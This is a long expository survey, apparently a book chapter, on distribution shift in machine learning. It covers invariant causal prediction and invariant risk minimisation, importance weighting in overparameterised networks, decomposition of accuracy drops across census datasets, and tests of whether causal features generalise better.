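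In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that distinguishes between individual covariates. It requires data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments. In Lopez-Paz's summary, the causes of a target are the predictors whose relation to it stays the same across environments. The method tests every possible set of covariates, keeps the sets for which the distribution of y given the set does not differ between environments, and reports the covariates common to all of them.

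Suppose the photographs come from two collections. In both, the label matches the shape 90% of the time. In the first, half the objects have shape 1 and the background matches the label 95% of the time. In the second, 80% of the objects have shape 1 and the background matches the label 80% of the time.

| What the analyst knows | Probability of label 1, first collection | Probability of label 1, second collection |
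|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B = 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| S = 1 and B = 0 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| S = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only the shape on its own has a stable relation to the label, so with enough data the method selects it. The background is the better predictor in the first collection, and an analyst who pooled the photographs might well use it. If both collections had the same share of each shape, the label would be equally common in both. The empty set would then pass the test too, and the method would report no causes, which is uninformative but avoids naming a wrong one. Testing every set is also difficult when there are many covariates, since even 20 have more than a million subsets.

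Testing sets of covariates makes little sense for real photographs, in which the covariates are pixels and no particular pixel is "the shape". In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors, including Lopez-Paz, proposed a method that learns the features as well. Their paper, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), splits a model into two parts. A representation φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w predicts the target from them. If Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e, the problem is

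min over φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w̄∘φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every training environment e.

Here w∘φ means applying φ first and then w. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the same kind of sum without the condition. For the two collections above, the condition rules out a representation that keeps the background, because the best predictions from that representation differ between the collections. A representation that keeps only the shape satisfies the condition. The method uses no data from the test distribution.

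Lopez-Paz repeats a numerical example from the 2019 paper. One input, X₁, is normal with variance e², where e differs between environments. The target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance e², and a second input, X₂, is Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on its cause, X₁, alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment, and only this regression stays the same. Regressing Y on both inputs gives 1/(e² + 1) for X₁ and e²/(e² + 1) for X₂, which are 0.5 and 0.5 if e = 1, but 0.1 and 0.9 if e = 3.

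A stable coefficient does not guarantee a smaller error, however. If the analyst fits both regressions at e = 1 and uses them at e = 3, the mean squared error is 9 for the invariant regression and only 2.5 for the one with both inputs, because X₂ still predicts Y very well. The invariant regression does better only when e is below about 0.58, or when X₂ stops following Y. For example, if e stayed at 1 but X₂ became unrelated noise with the same variance, the errors would be 1 for the invariant regression and 2 for the other. Whether an analyst should give up a useful but unstable feature depends on how much its relation to the target might change.

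### Does the method find the right features?

Arjovsky and his co-authors tested the method on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the data, gives the details. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. A model that uses colour is therefore more accurate in training than one that ignores it, but fails badly at test time. The best model that ignores colour is right 75% of the time in all three environments.

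The data have the same structure as the photographs with an imperfect shape. When the digit suggests label 1 and the colour suggests label 0, the probability of label 1 is 0.43 in the first environment, 0.25 in the second and 0.96 at test time. This change is a conditional shift, which importance weights based on the images would not correct.

The condition that w be best in every environment is very hard to enforce exactly. The usual approximation, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a number w fixed at 1. For each environment, it calculates how quickly the loss would change if w moved away from 1. This slope is zero if the output already has the best scale for that environment. IRMv1 adds the squared slope to the loss as a penalty, weighted by a constant λ. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tried variations of the coloured digits and found that this approximation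 can fail, most visibly when colour was the stable feature and the digit was not.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original authors' code to a different set of coloured digits, trying two ways of dividing the data into environments. The method did no better than ordinary training, although a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. Each label had two colours. If the two labels had no colours in common, colour would have predicted the label perfectly in every environment, and nothing in the data would have led the method to discard it.

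The condition can also be too weak when the stable features determine the label completely. If the label always equals the shape, its probability given both shape and background is the same in every environment, so a representation that keeps the background still satisfies the condition. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), later researchers tried to fix this by adding a penalty on how much information the representation keeps. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also reports that the method's success depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the misleading correlation is, which limits its advantage on real data.

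Lopez-Paz himself now writes that the evidence of the method's advantage over ordinary training "was limited". He blames how little information a single label contains and how difficult the optimisation problem is. He has not given up the idea, and in 2026 he published a book about it, *The Invariance Principle*.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Grunenwald and colleagues, who tested IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created misleading features in three ways. One was sample selection, in which they chose examples so that an irrelevant feature agreed with the label in 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other, then tested on examples where it always disagreed.

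| Text | Ordinary training, same distribution | IRMv1, same distribution | Ordinary training, after reversal | IRMv1, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| News articles | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Film descriptions | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

Across the nine combinations of text and misleading feature, IRMv1 gained between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points of accuracy after the reversal and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points without the reversal. The researchers also used biographies in which gender was associated with profession. They resampled the biographies so that the strength of this association differed between the training environments, then reversed the association at test time. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%.

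These tests suited the method because the researchers built the environments so that the misleading feature varied between them, and a complete reversal of that feature does the most damage to a model that relies on it. When they made the two environments identical, the method had no difference to detect and gave the same results as ordinary training. They cite earlier work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which the method helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers constructed them around a known bias. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so the results may not apply to a model trained from end to end.

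Their test with film reviews shows that a strong penalty can lower overall accuracy. They added one actor's name mostly to positive reviews and another's mostly to negative ones. With a large λ, the gap in accuracy between reviews with helpful names and reviews with misleading names fell from 30 to 6 percentage points, but accuracy over all the test reviews also fell, from 73.9% to 70.4%. A smaller λ raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but removed less of the reliance on names.

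In 2026, invariant risk minimisation is a standard baseline, and *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) is one paper that compares against it, in image classification. Researchers also build it into larger systems. *RMBRec* (2026) tried three versions in a product recommender and got the best results from one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

The main open question is where the environments come from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks whether the chosen environments vary enough to identify the stable predictor. Many datasets are not divided into environments. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) describes this as an obstacle to practical use, and cites work showing that the true environments cannot be recovered from the data without outside information.

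## Importance weights in deep neural networks

Invariant risk minimisation requires data from several environments, which many analysts don't have. Importance weighting needs only test inputs, so researchers also used it with deep neural networks. These networks compute a prediction through many layers of adjustable numbers called parameters. A large network can be overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than training cases. It can then label every training case correctly, including those that follow no pattern.

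Shimodaira's argument for weights concerned misspecified models, which have to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A network that makes no errors on the training data has none for the weights to move, so any effect they have must come from the training process itself.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. With labels coded as −1 and +1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the model's score multiplied by the label and is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins even after every prediction is correct. The weighted loss then approaches zero for any positive importance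 weights.

Suppose there are two training cases, one at x = −1 with label −1 and one at x = 1 with label +1. The model's score is ax + b, so its boundary is at −b/a. The second case has weight w. Once the margins are large, the two losses are close to e^(−(a−b)) and w e^(−(a+b)). Gradient descent keeps increasing a, while b settles at the value that makes the two losses equal:

b = ½ log w.

The boundary is therefore at −log w/(2a). With w = 100, it is at −0.23 when a = 10 and at −0.12 when a = 20, and it approaches 0 as a grows. Without weights, it stays at 0, which is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training cases. The effect of the weights fades slowly because a grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a = 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching a = 10.

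In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin boundary whenever a linear model can separate the classes. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights don't change this result. Giving a case a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and repeating a case doesn't change its distance from the boundary.

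### Cats, dogs and fading weights

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same thing happens in practical networks. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 collection. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. During training, they recorded the share of test images the network labelled as dogs.

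Early in training, the weights strongly affected this share, but after many epochs they had no clear relation to it. Networks with different weights also tended to label the same images as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The 82% is somewhat inflated relative to the 78%, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine starting points for each weighting, which removes some of the random variation.

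They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as matching took over 100 epochs to settle. Analysts typically train BERT on a new task for only three or four epochs, so they may stop while the weights still affect its predictions.

Cats and dogs may look different enough that the weights would not change a good classifier's predictions, so Byrd and Lipton repeated the test after reversing 5% of the labels in each class. A clear picture of a dog then has a 5% chance of being labeled "cat". If examples labeled "cat" have more than 19 times the weight of those labeled "dog", the classifier with the lowest expected weighted error classifies every picture as a cat. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the reversed labels too.

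Byrd and Lipton also tried three common additions to training:

- L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, which stops the scores from growing without limit. In the example with two cases, a penalty that held a at 10 would leave the boundary at about −0.2. With this penalty, the weights still affected the networks' predictions after 1,000 epochs.
- Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network. A network with it still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, and the response disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed it. They could not establish why.
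- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. It does not penalise large scores, and it did not restore the effect.

With L2 regularisation, the strength of the correction depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the importance weights, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose that size. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, confirmed that weights matter early in training but found that L2 regularisation restored some of their effect only when the training data were balanced.

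Removing training cases had a lasting effect on the network's predictions, but weighting them did not. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Discarding a case is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so it no longer limits where the decision boundary can go.

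### Larger models and misleading backgrounds

Networks that fit all the training data may use different features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using two image datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond hair is rare among the men.

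Each task has four groups, one for each combination of label and misleading feature. Sagawa and colleagues weighted every training image by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all groups counted equally. They increased the size of the model and recorded the worst-group error, which is the highest test error among the four groups.

| Worst-group test error | CelebA | Waterbirds |
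|---|---|---|
| No weights, any model size | over 50% | about 44% |
| Group weights, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Group weights, models large enough to fit all training images | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Group weights therefore helped small models and did little for large ones. Average error, however, fell as models grew, and without weights it reached 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. An analyst who looked only at the average would choose a large model that fails on blond men or on waterbirds over land.

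Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest cases. Suppose that, in 1,000 photographs, the background suggests the wrong bird in 50 and the visible shape suggests the wrong bird in 80. A model that uses the background has to memorise 30 fewer photographs than one that uses the shape, and importance weights don't change either count. This is how the network in the earlier example can rely on the background without making any training errors.

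Their simulations support this explanation. They generated 3,000 cases in which the misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and was less noisy than the useful one. With group weights, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the misleading feature with noise, or made it agree with the label only half the time, larger models did better. They also proved that a large enough linear model can have a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, but the proof requires at least 2,000 cases where the misleading feature agrees with the label for each case where it doesn't.

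If the memorisation argument is right, discarding cases from the larger groups should help. Suppose the analyst in the bird example keeps the 50 photographs with a misleading background and 50 of the others, chosen at random. A network that uses the background must still memorise 50 photographs, but one that uses the shape must memorise only about eight. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small model trained with weights. Its average error was 11.1%, more than twice that of the best network trained on all the images without weights.

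Strong L2 regularisation also reduced the worst-group error of large weighted models but raised their average error. The best results came from models that no longer fitted all the training images. On CelebA, a smaller model was better even with the strong penalty.

### Weights for inputs and weights for groups

Shimodaira's weights compare how common each input is in training and at test time. An analyst can estimate them from unlabelled test images without knowing what has changed. The weights in Sagawa's experiments require a record of the background, or of the person's gender, for every training image, so someone must already have identified that feature as a possible problem.

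The two kinds of weight are equal if each image shows clearly which bird and which background it contains, and if the images within each group have the same distribution in the training and test data. Each image then belongs to exactly one group, and the ratio of densities at that image is the group's share of the test data divided by the group's share of the training data. However, an analyst who estimates the ratio from pixels has to detect the change in background among many other differences, such as a new camera, that may have nothing to do with birds.

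Researchers who record the groups can also measure the worst-group error, choose a penalty that reduces it, or discard cases from the larger groups. These steps do not help with a feature that nobody has recorded. For example, if photographs of waterbirds often carry one agency's watermark, a network may still rely on the watermark after the backgrounds are balanced. Density weights would reflect a change in how common the watermark is, but a network that memorises the exceptions could still use it.

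The experiments with cats, dogs, hair and birds all weighted examples by class or group. The maximum-margin argument also applies to density weights, because it holds for any positive weights.

### Does training last long enough?

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a more complete theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They confirmed that if a linear model can separate the classes, any importance weights between fixed positive limits lead to the maximum-margin boundary. For networks trained with a penalty on the size of their parameters, they proved that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the best network approaches the same maximum whatever the importance weights. This result assumes that the network can separate the training data and has no intercept terms.

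In their theory, the weights still have some influence. For linear models, the bound on the remaining distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of training steps, and its size depends on the weights. Large weights on cases near the boundary can bring the model to that solution sooner. When the classes overlap, the weights also affect where the boundary ends up. Suppose three cases with label −1 and one with label +1 have the same input. With equal weights, a logistic model that fits this input freely gives label +1 a probability of 25%. If the positive case has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, the probability is 50%, however long training lasts.

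Xu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on a network's test error under covariate shift. The limit's first term is the density-weighted share of training cases whose margin falls below a chosen threshold. Its second term grows with the complexity of the network and the difference between the training and test inputs, and shrinks as the threshold rises. If the network classifies every training case correctly, a low enough threshold makes the first term zero, but the second remains. A shift can therefore raise the limit even when reweighting the training loss would not change the network.

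Their experiments used small generated datasets and a network with only five hidden units, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how long the effect lasts in a large network.

### A loss that keeps the weights relevant

Wang and colleagues argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. Logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin m grows, so a small increase in the margin cancels even a large weight. They replaced the tail of the loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m.

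In the example with two cases, this loss leads to the direction of (a, b) that minimises 1/(a−b) + w/(a+b) when a² + b² is fixed. The solution has

(a+b)/(a−b) = w^(1/3).

With w = 100, the boundary approaches −0.65 instead of 0, which puts it about 4.6 times as far from the heavily weighted case as from the other.

The usual importance weight may be too small. Wang and colleagues analysed linear classifiers in very high dimensions, where one class had τ times as many training cases as the other but the two were equally common at test time. The usual weight for the rarer class is τ. The team proved that a weight close to τ³ can bring the test error to zero as the data and dimensions grow, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at or above 12.5% if the imbalance is severe enough. Wang and colleagues raise weights to powers above 1 to strengthen their effect, whereas Shimodaira's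 method uses powers below 1 to limit their variance.

They then trained networks on ten times as many cats as dogs and on a 2% sample of the CelebA images, and tested them on balanced data. All the networks in this comparison fitted every training image.

| Test accuracy | Cats and dogs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary loss, usual weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
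| New loss, no weights | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| New loss, usual weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| New loss, weights raised to a power | 63.0% | 82.7% |

The new loss made the weights useful, but stopping early worked about as well. With the ordinary loss and the usual weights, early stopping gave 62.5% on cats and dogs and 84.9% on CelebA. Wang and colleagues chose the stopping point by importance-weighted accuracy on held-out images. A network cannot memorise images it has not trained on, so this measure can still reveal errors after the weights have stopped affecting the training loss.

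Discarding images to make the groups equal in size also worked well. On CelebA, the ordinary loss then reached 72.1% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 53.3% for the new loss after careful tuning. Average accuracy was almost the same, but the 72.1% result varied a lot between runs.

### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights during training. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen range, and one version repeatedly raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) compared a broad class of such methods with unweighted training, or ERM.

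Their argument is simplest for squared loss. Suppose a linear model with two coefficients has one training case, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. Starting from zero, each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients in the ratio 1:2, so training ends at (1, 2). An importance weight changes the length of the steps but not their direction. With several cases, the weights can change the path, but if the cases' input vectors are linearly independent, gradient descent can reach only one exact fit from a given starting point.

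Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. Ordinary training, importance weighting and the robust method all reached the same coefficients. A small L2 penalty didn't change this, but a penalty 100 times as large led to three different models, none of which fitted the training data exactly.

They extended the result for squared loss to very wide networks, whose predictions with and without reweighting become the same at every test input as the width grows. For classification, they could prove a similar result only for networks with L2 regularisation. If the training error is small enough, a reweighted network gives the same labels as a maximum-margin model that ignores the weights, at least where that model is confident.

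These theorems assume that the weights settle at positive values, so they don't apply to methods that discard cases. They also assume very long training. Zhai and colleagues reply that in two large comparisons on real applications, reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training even with early stopping. Those comparisons are a broader test than the one by Wang and colleagues, who found a benefit on two image datasets.

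*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) is more favourable to weighting. It proves that carefully designed weights can give a tighter bound on the statistical error of a weighted estimator in selected regions where predictions are more certain. This does not contradict Zhai and colleagues, because it doesn't show that weighting changes the solution that gradient descent finds for an overparameterised network.

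### Representations and language models

Work in 2026 has also returned to estimating the weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* uses one stage of training to learn a summary of the inputs that predicts y, then calculates density weights from that summary. For networks, it proves error bounds in which the difficulty of estimating the weights depends on the number of features in the summary rather than the number of raw inputs. The proof assumes that the summary keeps all the information about y.

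This condition is hard to guarantee for text, which an analyst has to turn into numbers before calculating any weights. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls importance weighting one of the most common ways to deal with distribution shift, but points out that the numbers may leave out relevant parts of the text. Suppose a model judges whether product reviews are favourable using summaries that don't record sarcasm. If sarcastic reviews are more common at test time, reviews with the same summary will be favourable less often than in training. P(y|summary) has then changed, even if P(y|x) for the full text has not, and weights based on the summary cannot correct for this. The paper derives limits on a language model's test performance from assumptions about how strongly the omitted variables matter.

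## Census data from American states: do real shifts change only the inputs?

Most researchers who developed importance weights assumed that P(y|x) stays the same, or designed selection rules that kept it the same. Checking this assumption on a real shift requires labelled cases from both distributions. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues used census and traffic records to train models on one place or year and test them on others. They then estimated how much of each drop in accuracy came from a change in P(x) and how much from a change in P(y|x).

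### Dividing a drop in accuracy

The method comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. An analyst can compare P(y|x) in two places only at inputs that occur in both. The method therefore defines a third distribution of inputs, S, which is high where training and test inputs are both common and zero where either is absent:

S(x) ∝ P_train(x) P_test(x) / [P_train(x) + P_test(x)].

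Let R_train(x) be the model's average loss at input x in the training distribution, and R_test(x) its average loss at the same input in the test distribution. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_train] − E_train[R_train], the effect of moving from the training inputs to the shared inputs.
2. E_S[R_test − R_train], the effect of changing P(y|x) while the inputs stay the same.
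3. E_test[R_test] − E_S[R_test], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the test inputs.

Suppose a model uses a person's occupation to predict whether they earn at least $50,000, and its training data comes from a state with no oil workers.

| | Shop workers | Office workers | Oil workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training state | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of new state | 30% | 40% | 30% |
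| Share of shared distribution | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Error rate in training state | 10% | 20% | unknown |
| Error rate in new state | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The overall error rises from 14% to 27%. With the shared inputs, it is 15% under the training state's P(y|x) and 20% under the new state's. The first term is 1 percentage point, because office workers are harder to predict and the shared distribution has more of them. The second term, which measures the change in P(y|x), is 5 points, or 38% of the 13-point increase, because office workers' pay relates differently to their occupation in the new state. The third is 7 points and comes mostly from the oil workers.

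With real data, the analyst doesn't know these shares, so they train a classifier to predict which state each person came from, as Bickel and his co-authors did for spam. If the two samples are equally large and r(x) is the probability that a person came from the new state, each training case gets weight r(x) and each test case gets weight 1 − r(x). Both weighted samples then follow the shared distribution. These weights never exceed 1, which avoids the extreme values that make ordinary importance weights unstable.

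Cai and colleagues use the three terms to choose a remedy. Their example is a model of employment that was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the first term is large, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If the second is large, the remedy is to collect new labels from Maryland or add covariates. If the third is large, it may be useful to survey the kinds of people who were rare in West Virginia.

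The division depends partly on convention. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from a simpler formula with two terms. The first term measures the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the training P(y|x), and the second measures the effect of then changing P(y|x). In the example, this requires the error rate that oil workers would have had in the training state, which the data can't determine. The change in P(y|x) would account for 4 of the 13 points if that rate were 40%, and for all 13 if it were 10%. The formula with three terms doesn't need this rate because it counts the oil workers as a change in inputs, whatever the reason for their errors.

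Another limit is that the method divides the loss of one model, so it doesn't measure how much P(y|x) has changed. If office workers had become easier to predict in the new state, the second term would be negative, and a gain in one group can cancel a loss in another. The analyst also has to measure R_train on held-out cases. A model that has memorised its training cases has a very low error on them, so overfitting would otherwise look like a change in P(y|x). Any difference in inputs that the classifier for the two states fails to detect will also look like a change in P(y|x).

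### What changed between the states

Liu and colleagues used five datasets. Three came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and cover income, changes of address and public health insurance. The other two cover taxi journeys and road accidents. They tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 model configurations. They then selected seven pairs of distributions to represent a range of shifts, and used the best version of XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to divide the drops in performance by type of shift.

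| Prediction | Training → test | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from P(y\|x) | R² between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
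| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The change in P(y|x) dominated in all five comparisons between places. A change in inputs dominated only in the comparison between years and in the last row, which the team constructed by training mostly on younger people and testing mostly on older people. That row shows that a change in inputs can also cause a large drop, but the researchers had to construct it because they found so few natural examples.

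The last column, which matters for choosing a model, shows how well accuracy on the training distribution predicts accuracy after the shift, across all the methods and settings. The relation was close in the two rows where the inputs dominated and weak in the others. The weakest relation was in the accident data, where the share from P(y|x) was 60%, so the relation did not simply weaken as that share grew.

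In the wider benchmark, Liu and colleagues looked at drops of more than 8 points. They attribute 80% of these mainly to changes in P(y|x) in the introduction, but 87.2% in a later section. In 70.2% of the pairs, changes in P(y|x) accounted for more than 60% of the drop. The number of pairs is unclear because they give 169 both as the number of all possible pairs in the seven settings and as the number with drops above 8 points, yet the New York pair, with a drop of 6.4 points, belongs only to the first group.

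These percentages are a poor guide to how often P(y|x) changes in general, because they leave out small drops and the pairs are not independent. Each of the three main census tasks has one training state and 50 possible targets, so those tasks supply 150 of the 169 pairs. If California has an unusual labour market, that will affect all 50 comparisons with it. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that when these models failed badly in a new place, the main reason was usually a different P(y|x).

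Earlier benchmarks would not have shown this. In each of five popular tabular datasets, including the Adult data that Zadrozny had used, the team trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest. In Adult, these groups were white men and non-white women. The models did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group, so P(y|x) was much the same in both groups.

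Liu and colleagues expect to see less of this problem with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. A row in a census table leaves out much of what determines someone's income.

### English in Puerto Rico

The comparison between California and Puerto Rico shows how an omitted variable can affect the result. Liu and colleagues used a decision tree to find where P(y|x) differed most, which was among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Their work often depends on communication, but the income data did not record how well people spoke English. Adding this variable from the census records and retraining the models reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

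This may be a case of Storkey's source component shift, like the parts from two factories. Suppose managers who speak English equally well earn the same in both places, but fewer managers in Puerto Rico speak it well. An analyst whose inputs leave out English ability would see a change in P(y|x), which would become covariate shift once that variable was added.

A large second term could mean that employers in Puerto Rico pay differently for the same work and skills, or that the workers differ in a way nobody recorded. The decomposition cannot distinguish these cases, so the finding that P(y|x) dominated holds for the columns in these datasets. It does not show that the underlying causes of income differ from state to state.

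The improvement does not prove that language was the cause. Pay for all kinds of work may be lower in Puerto Rico, and poor English may be associated with low pay in California for other reasons. A model that uses English ability could then predict Puerto Rican incomes well by coincidence. The team presents the case as an illustration and says only that the missing variable "may be one cause". Adding English ability made no significant difference when they tested the models on South Dakota. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues attribute 65% of the 9.9-point drop there to a change in P(y|x).

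Adding 250 labelled people from the group with the largest differences also improved accuracy in Puerto Rico, and did so more than adding 250 people chosen at random. Methods that rebalance the training data did not clearly improve on ordinary XGBoost, and methods that minimise the worst-case loss ranked high in some settings and low in others.

### Do causal features transfer better?

If the relation between a target and its causes is stable, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new place. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from the collection of tabular shifts in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*.

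The researchers consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task. For predicting diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as "causal". Obesity was "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. They trained a range of models on each set of features and tested them on groups outside the training data, such as people of another race in the diabetes task.

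Models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the original and the new groups in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. The broader "arguably causal" set also did at least as well as the strictly causal one in every task. The drop in accuracy from the original to the new groups was significantly smaller with all the features in seven tasks. It was smaller with the strictly causal set only for hospital mortality, where that model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new groups.

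Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough data to run them. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it.

One objection is that the causal sets were often too small to predict much. The two tasks based on intensive-care records had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt called five causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the majority label. The larger sets of arguably causal features partly answer this objection. The researchers also removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. Some subsets did clearly better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested,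 which is almost certainly a cause.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the experiment did not meet the conditions of the causal theory, which guarantees stability only when the model includes all the direct causes. They looked again at three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target had changed most, while the relations of many non-causal features had hardly changed. They say that either the classification was wrong or unrecorded variables had distorted the relations.

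They also simulated a target equal to ax + s(b·r) plus noise, where x is the "causal" feature and r is a list of other features. The sign s was +1 in training. Using all the features was better if s stayed at +1, but using x alone was better if s changed to −1. Suppose r is a single feature, independent of x, with mean zero and variance 1, b is 1, and the noise has variance 1. The model with both features then has a mean squared error of 1 before the reversal and 5 after it, while the model with x alone has an error of 2 in both cases. But the equation as written makes r a cause of the target too, so the simulation shows the value of a stable feature more clearly than the value of a causal one.

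Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results contradict only the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in typical tabular datasets, not the theory itself. They compare this with the finding that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Machlanski and colleagues explain why causal features did poorly here, but they don't give an analyst a way to know in advance which features will be stable. Without that knowledge, using all the features was the better choice on these data.

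Nastl and Hardt suggest their own explanation. If the groups differ only by a positive reweighting, the most accurate rule for one group is also the most accurate for the others. This is true if the weights depend on x alone, which is covariate shift with overlap. The explanation may be compatible with the seemingly conflicting results Liu's team found in similar census data, because the best rule needs only the more probable label at each x, and as Hein showed for spam, that label can stay the same when the probabilities change. Nastl and Hardt's income task also had 23 features instead of nine, and a longer list is more likely to include a proxy for an unrecorded variable.

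### Audits since 2025

Recent medical studies also find changes in P(y|x), but few separate the two kinds of change as carefully. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names different standards of care and unrecorded factors, such as genetic alterations, as likely sources of such changes between groups of patients. Data for checking this are scarce. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), the intensive-care dataset eICU is a rare public source that covers many hospitals. The paper also cites work in which several leading correction methods failed to improve predictions of death across those hospitals.

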